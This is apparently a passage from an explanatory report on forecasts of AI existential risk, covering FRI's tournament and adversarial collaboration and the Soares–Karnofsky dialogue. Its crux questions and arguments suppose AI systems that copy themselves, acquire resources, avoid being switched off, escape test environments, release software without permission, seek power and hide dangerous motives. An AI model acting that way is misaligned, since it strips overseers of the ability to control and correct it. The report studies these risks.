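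The point about remote villages is a good reason to think the population won't fall below 5,000, but a weaker reason to think humans would stay in charge. Some of the gap between these forecasts and those of the most worried researchers may therefore come from the questions FRI asked.

The teams also disagreed about whether advanced AI would come soon. Sceptics pointed to earlier failed predictions and thought current methods might need new breakthroughs. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that many of the others saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had disappointed people before. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey's guess that about half the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

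FRI's survey after the tournament seems to help check this guess. FRI asked people to assume that AGI, defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, in the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| In the survey, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

(The first row includes only people who also answered the survey, so its figures are lower than the full groups'.)

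Hadshar and FRI conclude that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction if they assume AGI. But the survey question, as they quote it, asks for the chance of "human extinction" without saying that AI must cause it. Superforecasters answered 1% and experts 6%, the same as their earlier medians for extinction from any cause. If participants read the question literally, assuming AGI may have changed their estimates very little. The survey therefore can't show how much of the disagreement was about when AGI will arrive.

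### How little they moved

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side "materially moved the other's views", although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. FRI's announcement says this was true even of the most active participants. According to Alexander, FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their forecasts.

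Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed all the evidence impartially. They think people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially about the distant future, where no result would soon show they were wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried others would be.

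The first of these findings can be explained without assuming bad reasoning. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that life will go on much as usual until an AI suddenly becomes dangerous should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the century. The second finding is harder to dismiss, since it shows that the most worried participants misjudged other people's opinions.

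Alexander did not take part in the tournament, but he changed his estimate more than most participants did. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He was unwilling to go as low as the experts, partly because McCluskey's description of the sceptics' arguments had not impressed him. He also joked that he was following the example of the forecasters, who had ignored each other's opinions.

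### Criticisms of the tournament

FRI's report says that it could not claim that the experts who signed up represented their fields, and describes how hard they were to recruit. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement had worried about AI for years, so the way FRI recruited experts could have raised their median forecast. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suspected that experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risk were more open to strange ideas than their colleagues.

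McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He thought FRI had chosen experts who had some respectable publication on a relevant danger, which made them better informed than politicians or news commentators, though perhaps not by much.

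Alexander defended both groups' basic competence. He estimated from the history of natural plagues that a major one had about a 20% chance of happening by 2100, though it might not be deadly enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he found both estimates reasonable because medicine has improved. The two groups largely agreed on global warming and disagreed mainly about events that have never happened, where past data give less guidance.

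A different group of forecasters could have given a different estimate. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe much like the one FRI asked about at around 30%, while the superforecasters put it at 9%. Alexander suggested that people worried about existential risk are especially common on Metaculus. Metaculus's estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI had risen from 6% to 15% by the time he wrote in 2023.

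Participants also complained about the work. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about a pandemic, then often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had trouble remembering the reasons behind the forecast. This participant found other people's notes hastily written and felt no connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up video calls, having never had a good conversation about such complicated subjects in a comment thread.

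McCluskey thought participants had to discuss too many questions. He counted 59, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. (FRI's total of 172 probably treats each date as a separate question.) He would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would surpass humans. These complaints suggest the tournament was a weak test of persuasion, because many participants may never have seen the strongest version of the other side's case or had time to think about it.

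The wording of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. A critic asked whether the same effect partly explained the experts' figures for AI. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still change the results a great deal.

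### The first forecasts to be scored

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the 172 questions, which covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual result on four AI tests. The last column below shows how much credit the experts earned for their forecasts relative to the superforecasters.

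| AI test | Superforecasters | Experts | Credit to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad, close to the 8% Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky. The superforecasters' probability was less than a third of Christiano's.

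If the four results were independent, they would give the experts' view about 6 bits of evidence, enough to multiply its weight by 64. But they were not independent, because all four reflected language models improving faster than most people expected. If models could win gold only in a world where they also did this well on the other three tests, the four results together would provide no more than the 1.9 bits from the gold alone. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, which still clearly favours the experts on the speed of AI progress.

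On clean energy both groups expected too much change, and the experts were further out.

| Result in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The AI experts and the energy experts both expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. The AI experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters, while the energy experts were further from it. The energy results don't reflect on the AI experts' judgement, but they do show that specialists can be too optimistic about how fast their own field will progress.

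Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and FRI found no statistically significant difference between them. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, however, neither beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

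### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

FRI had hoped that accuracy on these early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Among these participants, FRI found almost no relationship between accuracy over three years and fear of extinction. This undermines any argument that assumes people who are right about the near future share a particular view of the century. Sceptics might otherwise have cited the superforecasters' proven record as a reason to believe their low estimate of the danger, while people worried about AI might have replied that the experts' high estimate was more credible because they foresaw AI progress better.

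However, the absence of a correlation is only weak evidence that there is no connection. There were only 38 questions, many of them were easy, and most were not about AI. The participants were also so similar in accuracy that a real connection would be hard to detect. A longer record on AI questions alone could still reveal one.

A person can expect a language model to do well on mathematics problems and still think that people will keep control of much more capable systems. In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators. This was one reason FRI searched for better cruxes in 2023.

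If AI causes no catastrophe, the outcome will help only a little in showing which group forecast better. The superforecasters will outscore the experts by about 0.005 bits if there is no catastrophe by 2030, and by about 0.15 bits if there is none by 2100. A catastrophe by 2100 would put the experts ahead by about 2.5 bits.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030. In one that could make a larger difference, FRI asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits if he does, and the superforecasters will gain 0.12 if he doesn't. Either result would be much stronger evidence about how soon AGI arrives than about whether AI will kill people.

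### Later panels

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about AI roughly every month. It began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, more than ten times the number of AI specialists who answered the tournament's extinction questions.

The panel's forecasts suggest that experts and superforecasters now largely agree about when advanced AI will arrive. In 2022, the median date for an AI passing a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2045 among experts. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The gap has apparently shrunk from fifteen years to three,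 and the superforecasters' date is now slightly earlier.

Those figures come from different questions, though. The 2026 definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than passing for a human in conversation. The 2026 dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes them earlier because it excludes the possibility that AGI comes later or never. The experts' median probability that it will arrive before 2100, meaning that most of the panel will agree it exists, was 80%.

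FRI also chose the new panel's experts from a wider range of fields, so they may never have been as worried about AI as the experts in the tournament. The gap could have narrowed because superforecasters changed their minds, because FRI asked different experts, or both. To measure convergence properly, FRI would have to ask the 2022 participants the same questions again. Even if the two groups agreed on when AGI would arrive, they could still disagree about what it would do afterward, which was the question that divided them most.

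Both groups underestimated AI progress in 2022, and the panel's experts may still be doing so. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI says that recent results on AI tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

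## The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI to look for evidence that might bring their estimates together. Each group learned to state the other's arguments well, but the gap between their estimates narrowed only a little. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because of political events outside the study.

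### Research designed by opponents

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", according to the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. In such a collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree, before seeing any results, on what would count as evidence for each side. They often appoint a neutral arbiter. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran FRI's study, add that each side should first show that it can describe the other's view fairly.

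Psychologists have used adversarial collaboration to study whether political views are linked to rigid thinking. Some thought people on the right are more rigid, others that people at both extremes are, and others that left and right are much the same. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested all three ideas together in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. They agreed to measure rigidity by how far people fail to change their beliefs in line with evidence, published their plans in advance, and ran two studies with 6,181 people in the United States. An earlier version of the paper was subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question". A team that held only one of these views could have picked a measure that suited it.

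In a debate, each side chooses its own evidence and nobody has to say what would change their mind. Ordinary co-authors usually share a view, so they have little reason to object to a design that favours it. One scholar quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said that opponents had to agree at the start on what made a good project, instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected. One arbiter avoided learning which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

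In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the aim of adversarial collaboration as a decisive test, but scholars who have tried the method rarely report one. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark heard from 29 people in 13 projects. None said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had changed their minds too little, but 27 said they would do it again. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the people with the worst experiences are probably missing.

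Opponents can also agree on a test that matters little to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which concerns a comparison of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. FRI faced the same difficulty, because its participants disagreed about the whole century but needed questions that could be answered within a few years.

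### How FRI ran its study

In psychology, opponents in an adversarial collaboration agree on what would count as evidence and then collect it. FRI's participants collected no data, because no experiment can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. They looked for future events that would change their estimates, and FRI's researchers wrote the report. The result was an agreement about what evidence to look for by 2030.

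The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in FRI's 2022 tournament. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to say more than 10%. FRI started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already discussed the subject at length without becoming very worried, persuasion was difficult. The results may not apply to people with views in between.

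FRI asked participants for three to ten hours of work a week for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. They argued mostly on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

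The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the economy or the population tiny for at least a million years.

### How far the two groups moved

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
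| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' medians ended five points closer together, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's median rose while its mean fell. A sixth sceptic appeared to raise their estimate, but only because of a typing error in the first forecast.

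OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave this reaction as a reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research had begun to look possible. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and the study may have prompted that thinking. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as FRI defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

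Much of the narrowing could have happened without either side persuading the other. Suppose the political news had led everyone to cut their estimate by a fifth. Someone at 25% would drop to 20%, and someone at 0.10% to 0.08%. The gap would shrink by almost five points, although both had reacted to the news in the same way.

FRI drew a modest conclusion about the method. The journal version of its work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

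### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. One was that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other, as some readers of the 2022 tournament suspected. FRI checked this at the end by asking all participants to name the three best arguments on each side.

The sceptics' list of reasons for doubt included the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of evidence for mostly theoretical arguments. They also expected people to notice dangerous systems and control them. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics described the other side about as well, mentioning rapid progress, the unsolved problem of alignment and the incentives that push companies to be careless. But they gave more weight than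 the concerned group did to the argument that people should be cautious about a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely.

FRI calls this moderate evidence that poor engagement was not the main explanation. Seven of the eleven sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

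Listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding. When Soares tested Shah's understanding of MIRI's view, he judged the answer himself and found it incomplete. FRI did not directly ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and it acknowledges that some deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks. It has strong evidence that the sceptics had heard the case for worry, but weaker evidence that they had absorbed it.

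### Questions with an answer by 2030

FRI's next explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen in the near future. To test this, it turned the 33 most promising ideas for cruxes into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour each on four questions.

The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%, but neither would have changed their estimate of the risk if it happened. Nor would they have changed it if American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, which many participants thought was either unrelated to the danger or not very unusual.

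These are some of the questions that mattered more. The estimates are group medians, to be compared with starting points of about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities in AI | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
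| The median superforecaster gives extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Both groups wanted to know whether their own side would change its mind, but their other questions differed. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment and about war. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether AI would seek power in practice, for example by interfering in an election. Evidence that resolved one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views.

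Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The five researchers in the table were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If three of them halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. This question was expected to push a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant furthest apart, because both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, and if the researchers didn't, the concerned participants would become more worried while most sceptics would not change their estimates.

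Rosenberg and colleagues think that few participants meant to copy their peers. A superforecaster who imagines other superforecasters becoming alarmed in 2030 will probably assume that they saw something alarming. The answers still show whose judgement people trusted. A sceptic called Gus (all names are pseudonyms) said that if the alignment researchers could not convince him now, he was not sure why a change in their views should convince him.

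People's answers to these questions were not very stable. FRI asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The median concerned participant put the risk in that scenario at 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour's, so they went from being more worried by such events to being less worried. There is little evidence on whether people can make conditional forecasts accurately, and FRI had to discard thirteen logically inconsistent answers.

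### The best shared crux

The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR, or a project with similar objectives, would conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild". METR, which was still called ARC Evals when the study began, measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

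FRI compared each of the eleven sceptics with each of the eleven concerned participants, for a total of 121 pairs. Some version of this question was the best available crux for 49 pairs. The runner-up, a question about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, was the best crux for only seven.

The typical pair were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%.

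| | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between Yael and Blake from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Almost all of that narrowing comes from the expected change in Yael's estimate. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects her estimate to fall to about 21.1% on average. Yael expects Blake's to rise by about 0.004 points.

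Learning the answer to the question could reduce disagreement more between people whose forecasts of that answer were further apart. Riley, who was concerned, put the chance of a yes at 55%, while Flint, a sceptic, put it at 1%. Riley's estimate of the risk would rise from 30% to 35% after a yes and fall to about 24% after a no. Since Flint was almost certain of a no, he expected Riley's estimate to fall by about six points. By FRI's measure, learning the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement.

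Nearly all the sceptics said that a yes would worry them more. One sceptic, James, disagreed, partly because the abilities might be barely present and partly because their discovery would lead people to strengthen safeguards. The concerned participants were more divided. Some thought a yes would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others thought that finding these abilities in a test, before they had done serious damage, would show that the tests worked. This is why the concerned group's median in the earlier table is 25%, the same as before the event.

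Even a yes would leave a large gap between the groups, because the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold but only to 1%. A yes would still be a clear success for the concerned group's forecasting. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the concerned group would gain 4.6 bits of epistemic credit from a yes, and the sceptics would gain 0.4 bits from a no.

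FRI's second-best shared crux was whether the computing power needed to match the best results on a leading AI test would drop a hundredfold within a single month. Both groups thought such a drop would probably mean that AI had found ways to improve itself. The median sceptic gave it a 2% chance and the median concerned participant about 15%. A drop like this is close to the kind of event that Yudkowsky and Christiano had failed to turn into a bet. The expected reduction in disagreement for a typical pair was only 1.4%.

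### How evaluations and incidents bear on it

A single test or accident is unlikely to settle the METR question, because the wording requires all three abilities. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment or enters a computer system it was told to leave alone, that is evidence that it can get around some controls, but not that it could obtain the money and computers to keep itself running or survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR or a similar project would also have to conclude that the models have these abilities, so a company's report of an incident might persuade many people without meeting the terms.

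In other ways the condition is easier to meet than a reader might think. The model must be able to devise good strategies for copying itself, but it need not have carried them out or harmed anyone, so an evaluator could answer yes from tests alone. The phrase "a project with similar objectives" is loose enough that people might disagree about whether it covers a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

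The evaluations of 2026 described earlier bear on the question only indirectly. By May, METR's tests indicated that a leading model could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. An AI would probably need to manage tasks this long to acquire resources and set up copies of itself, so the result is a reason to put the chance of a yes above the 1% that the median sceptic gave in 2023. But completing long, ordinary technical tasks doesn't show that a model can evade people trying to switch it off. The International AI Safety Report judged in the same year that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. This doesn't amount to a no either, since a model could have weak forms of all three abilities and still be far from able to overpower anyone.

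The question could resolve as yes at any time, but not as no until after the end of 2030. If it resolves as no, the sceptics would be right but would not have learned much, because they already expected that result. FRI published the forecasts under invented names, so participants would have to identify themselves before others could check whether their views have changed since 2023.

### The next thousand years

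The third explanation FRI examined concerned the distant future, about which the two groups agreed far more. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

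In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics gave reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might take much longer to improve than software, and an AI would need some way to act physically before it could control resources. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

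At one participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of harms: extinction caused by AI (whether through misuse, intention or accident), the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these harms first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
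| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians for separate questions, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Over the whole period, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of these harms and the median sceptic 30%. The sceptics were therefore not confident that AI would turn out well. One said a 1% chance of catastrophe was already a high risk. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

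The groups agree less than the totals of 30% and 40% suggest, because they expect harm at very different times. The first row of the table is more useful than the total to a government deciding what to do about AI now, and nobody has shown that they can forecast accurately as far ahead as the year 3000. Still, the figures weaken the idea that sceptics think advanced AI is harmless. Many of them seem to think that people will have a long time to prepare for it.

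The groups also disagreed about economic growth, the measure Christiano had used to define a slow takeoff. FRI asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. Every concerned participant gave this at least a 15% chance, and no sceptic went above 11.2%. But people in both groups disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make them more worried about a catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some took rapid growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought an economy could grow so fast only if people had learned to control the technology. A bet on explosive growth, like the one between MacAskill and Moll, may therefore not settle disagreements about the danger.

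### How much of the gap came from the definitions

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that its focus on extinction was confusing and possibly misleading. This reader mostly agreed with the concerned group, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than some other extremely bad outcome. Such a person would look considerably more sceptical on the institute's main question than on a broader one.

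In FRI's figures from the end of the study, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high. This suggests that the narrow definition explains much of the ratio between the two groups' estimates. It doesn't explain the difference in percentage points, which was larger for the wider set (about 27) than for an existential catastrophe (about 20).

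FRI also asked about an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. Many sceptics thought humanity would avoid extinction because the last survivors in remote places would be hard to find, but that difficulty doesn't apply to this question. The median sceptic gave the event a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 32%. With this broader definition, the sceptics' estimate was about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, but the two groups were still far apart.

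The question about AI replacing humans as the main force in the world is harder to interpret. The same reader asked whether it would include a future in which people follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests, or one in which humans gradually turn themselves into machines. Some participants said they would not necessarily regard such a change as bad. The gap between 2045 and 2450 may therefore partly reflect different ideas of what counts as displacement. FRI has said better definitions might make its takeover forecasts more useful.

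Technical criteria can also cause problems. A reader commenting on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's post complained that one condition in the report was much harder to meet than those listed beside it. The reader thought the task would take a team of human engineers for a leading model that runs on specialised hardware.

### Different ways of judging evidence

FRI's last explanation was that the two groups disagreed about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics reasoned from the past, in which humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world has usually changed slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from how many large animals died out on most continents after humans arrived. To them, the extraordinary claim was that people would go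 on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

Teshi, a concerned participant, pointed out that the two sides also set up their calculations differently. Sceptics tended to ask what would have to go wrong for everyone to die. With invented numbers, if four things must go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Concerned participants tended to ask what would have to go right for people to survive. If three things must go right and each has a 70% chance, the chance of survival is 0.7³, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of disaster. Moderate-sounding guesses can lead to either answer. As in Shah's exchange with Matthew Gray, the result also depends on whether the steps are independent.

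Teshi's distinction helps explain why the groups could learn each other's arguments without adopting them. A sceptic who hears a new reason why alignment is hard may raise their estimate of the chance of one step from 30% to 40%. In the invented example, this raises their estimate of the chance of disaster only from 0.8% to about 1.1%.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics doubted that a long theoretical argument could predict the future of a complicated world, and wanted to see AI behave dangerously before they became much more worried. The concerned participants thought past trends were a poor guide to something so new. FRI warns that each side may therefore find its report frustrating. Concerned readers will look for specific answers to their arguments and find sceptics repeating that the future is hard to predict, while sceptical readers will look for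 an account of exactly how the disaster would happen and often not find a definite one.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on the other three. FRI noticed these differences in the participants' comments, but did not measure anyone's general outlook or test whether that outlook predicted their estimates. Its clearest numbers are on whose change of mind would matter to whom, and these could reflect group loyalty as well as a way of reasoning. FRI also noticed that the sceptics worked longer, answered emails more fully and met more deadlines, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. But it recruited superforecasters for one group and mostly AI researchers for the other, so these habits may reveal more about the two occupations than about why people fear AI.

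## Dialogues that set out to record agreement

Between 2022 and 2025, people from different camps held at least four exchanges in which they tried to describe their disagreement in terms both sides accepted, and they largely succeeded. Some later changed their estimates, but mostly because of evidence on questions other than the cruxes they had named.

### Whether AI can do research without becoming dangerous

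In late 2022 Nate Soares read drafts of Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI risk and told him they left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. The two discussed it in writing, and Karnofsky drafted a summary that they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky (2023) says they probably spent more time on the summary than on the discussion. Soares reviewed the whole summary and "broadly" endorsed its account of his view.

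They agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions. They also agreed that rewarding AI for ever more ambitious results would probably produce such a system, because the AI would learn to avoid only the harmful acts its overseers could catch.

To find where they disagreed, Karnofsky proposed a training method that he considered unusually safe. Developers would make a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, able to do the work of a top alignment researcher. They would then use about ten rounds of further training to make it imitate one such researcher, Alice. Both men thought a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe, but Soares still expected the method to fail.

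1. Research that makes a real difference would take Alice into situations unlike anything in the training data.
2. To predict what she does there, the AI has to learn general habits, such as removing obstacles and reconsidering what it is trying to achieve.
3. These habits are everywhere in human behaviour and serve any goal. If the AI learns them badly, it will notice that it is making no progress and correct itself.
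4. Nothing similar corrects its reluctance to do harm. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would someone who secretly planned to conquer the world, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her motives.
5. The AI therefore becomes dangerous before it becomes reliably safe, or else it never becomes useful.

Karnofsky doubted the second and fourth steps. He thought an AI could do good alignment research while being stupid in many ways and reflecting very little on its aims. He called this perhaps the more important crux, because if he were wrong about it, he would also find it much less plausible that training could make the AI safe.

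Soares was about 85% confident in his argument. Karnofsky gave no figure of his own, but thought that someone who had studied the question in more detail might reasonably reach 70%. These are not probabilities of doom, which Soares thought could come about in several other ways. Karnofsky said the exchange had changed his views somewhat, because he had not understood this argument before, but he wasn't sure that his p(doom) had changed at all. Soares (2023) says in *Truth and Advantage* that Karnofsky considered these issues somewhat beside the original point of his essay, and that they hardly appeared in its final draft.

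Karnofsky also wrote down what should change each man's mind. Soares should worry less if AI became the main contributor to alignment papers as good as the weaker ones on a list of recent work, while still being built by roughly the methods of 2023 and still being silly in many ways. Karnofsky should worry more if AI was often the lead author of papers as interesting as the average one in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment.

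Soares doubted that the signal would be clear, because he thought much of the alignment work that others admired was hopeless. Karnofsky predicted that if they judged the same papers differently, each would feel vindicated. He asked Soares to name a minimum standard, but the summary doesn't contain one. AI now does a noticeable share of the research at some companies, but finding out whether this test has been met would still require asking both men.

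### How soon AI could do remote work

*AI Timelines* records a three-hour written dialogue from November 2023 between three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Oliver Habryka moderated. They began with forecasts all three had already made of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's thirteen and Erdil's forty.

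Kokotajlo and Cotra expected much the same kind of AI, built from language models. They disagreed about how much work it would take to make that AI useful, and whether companies would succeed while they could still expand quickly by spending more on available chips. Kokotajlo thought they probably would, and Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She said it was hard to argue about 25% versus 50% because the difference is a single bit of evidence.

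Erdil disagreed with Cotra about how far to trust forecasts based on computing power. He gave a 50% chance that they had captured most of what matters, and said he would have roughly agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of this. He saw no other clear route to such an AI, so his estimate for the other 50% was much later.

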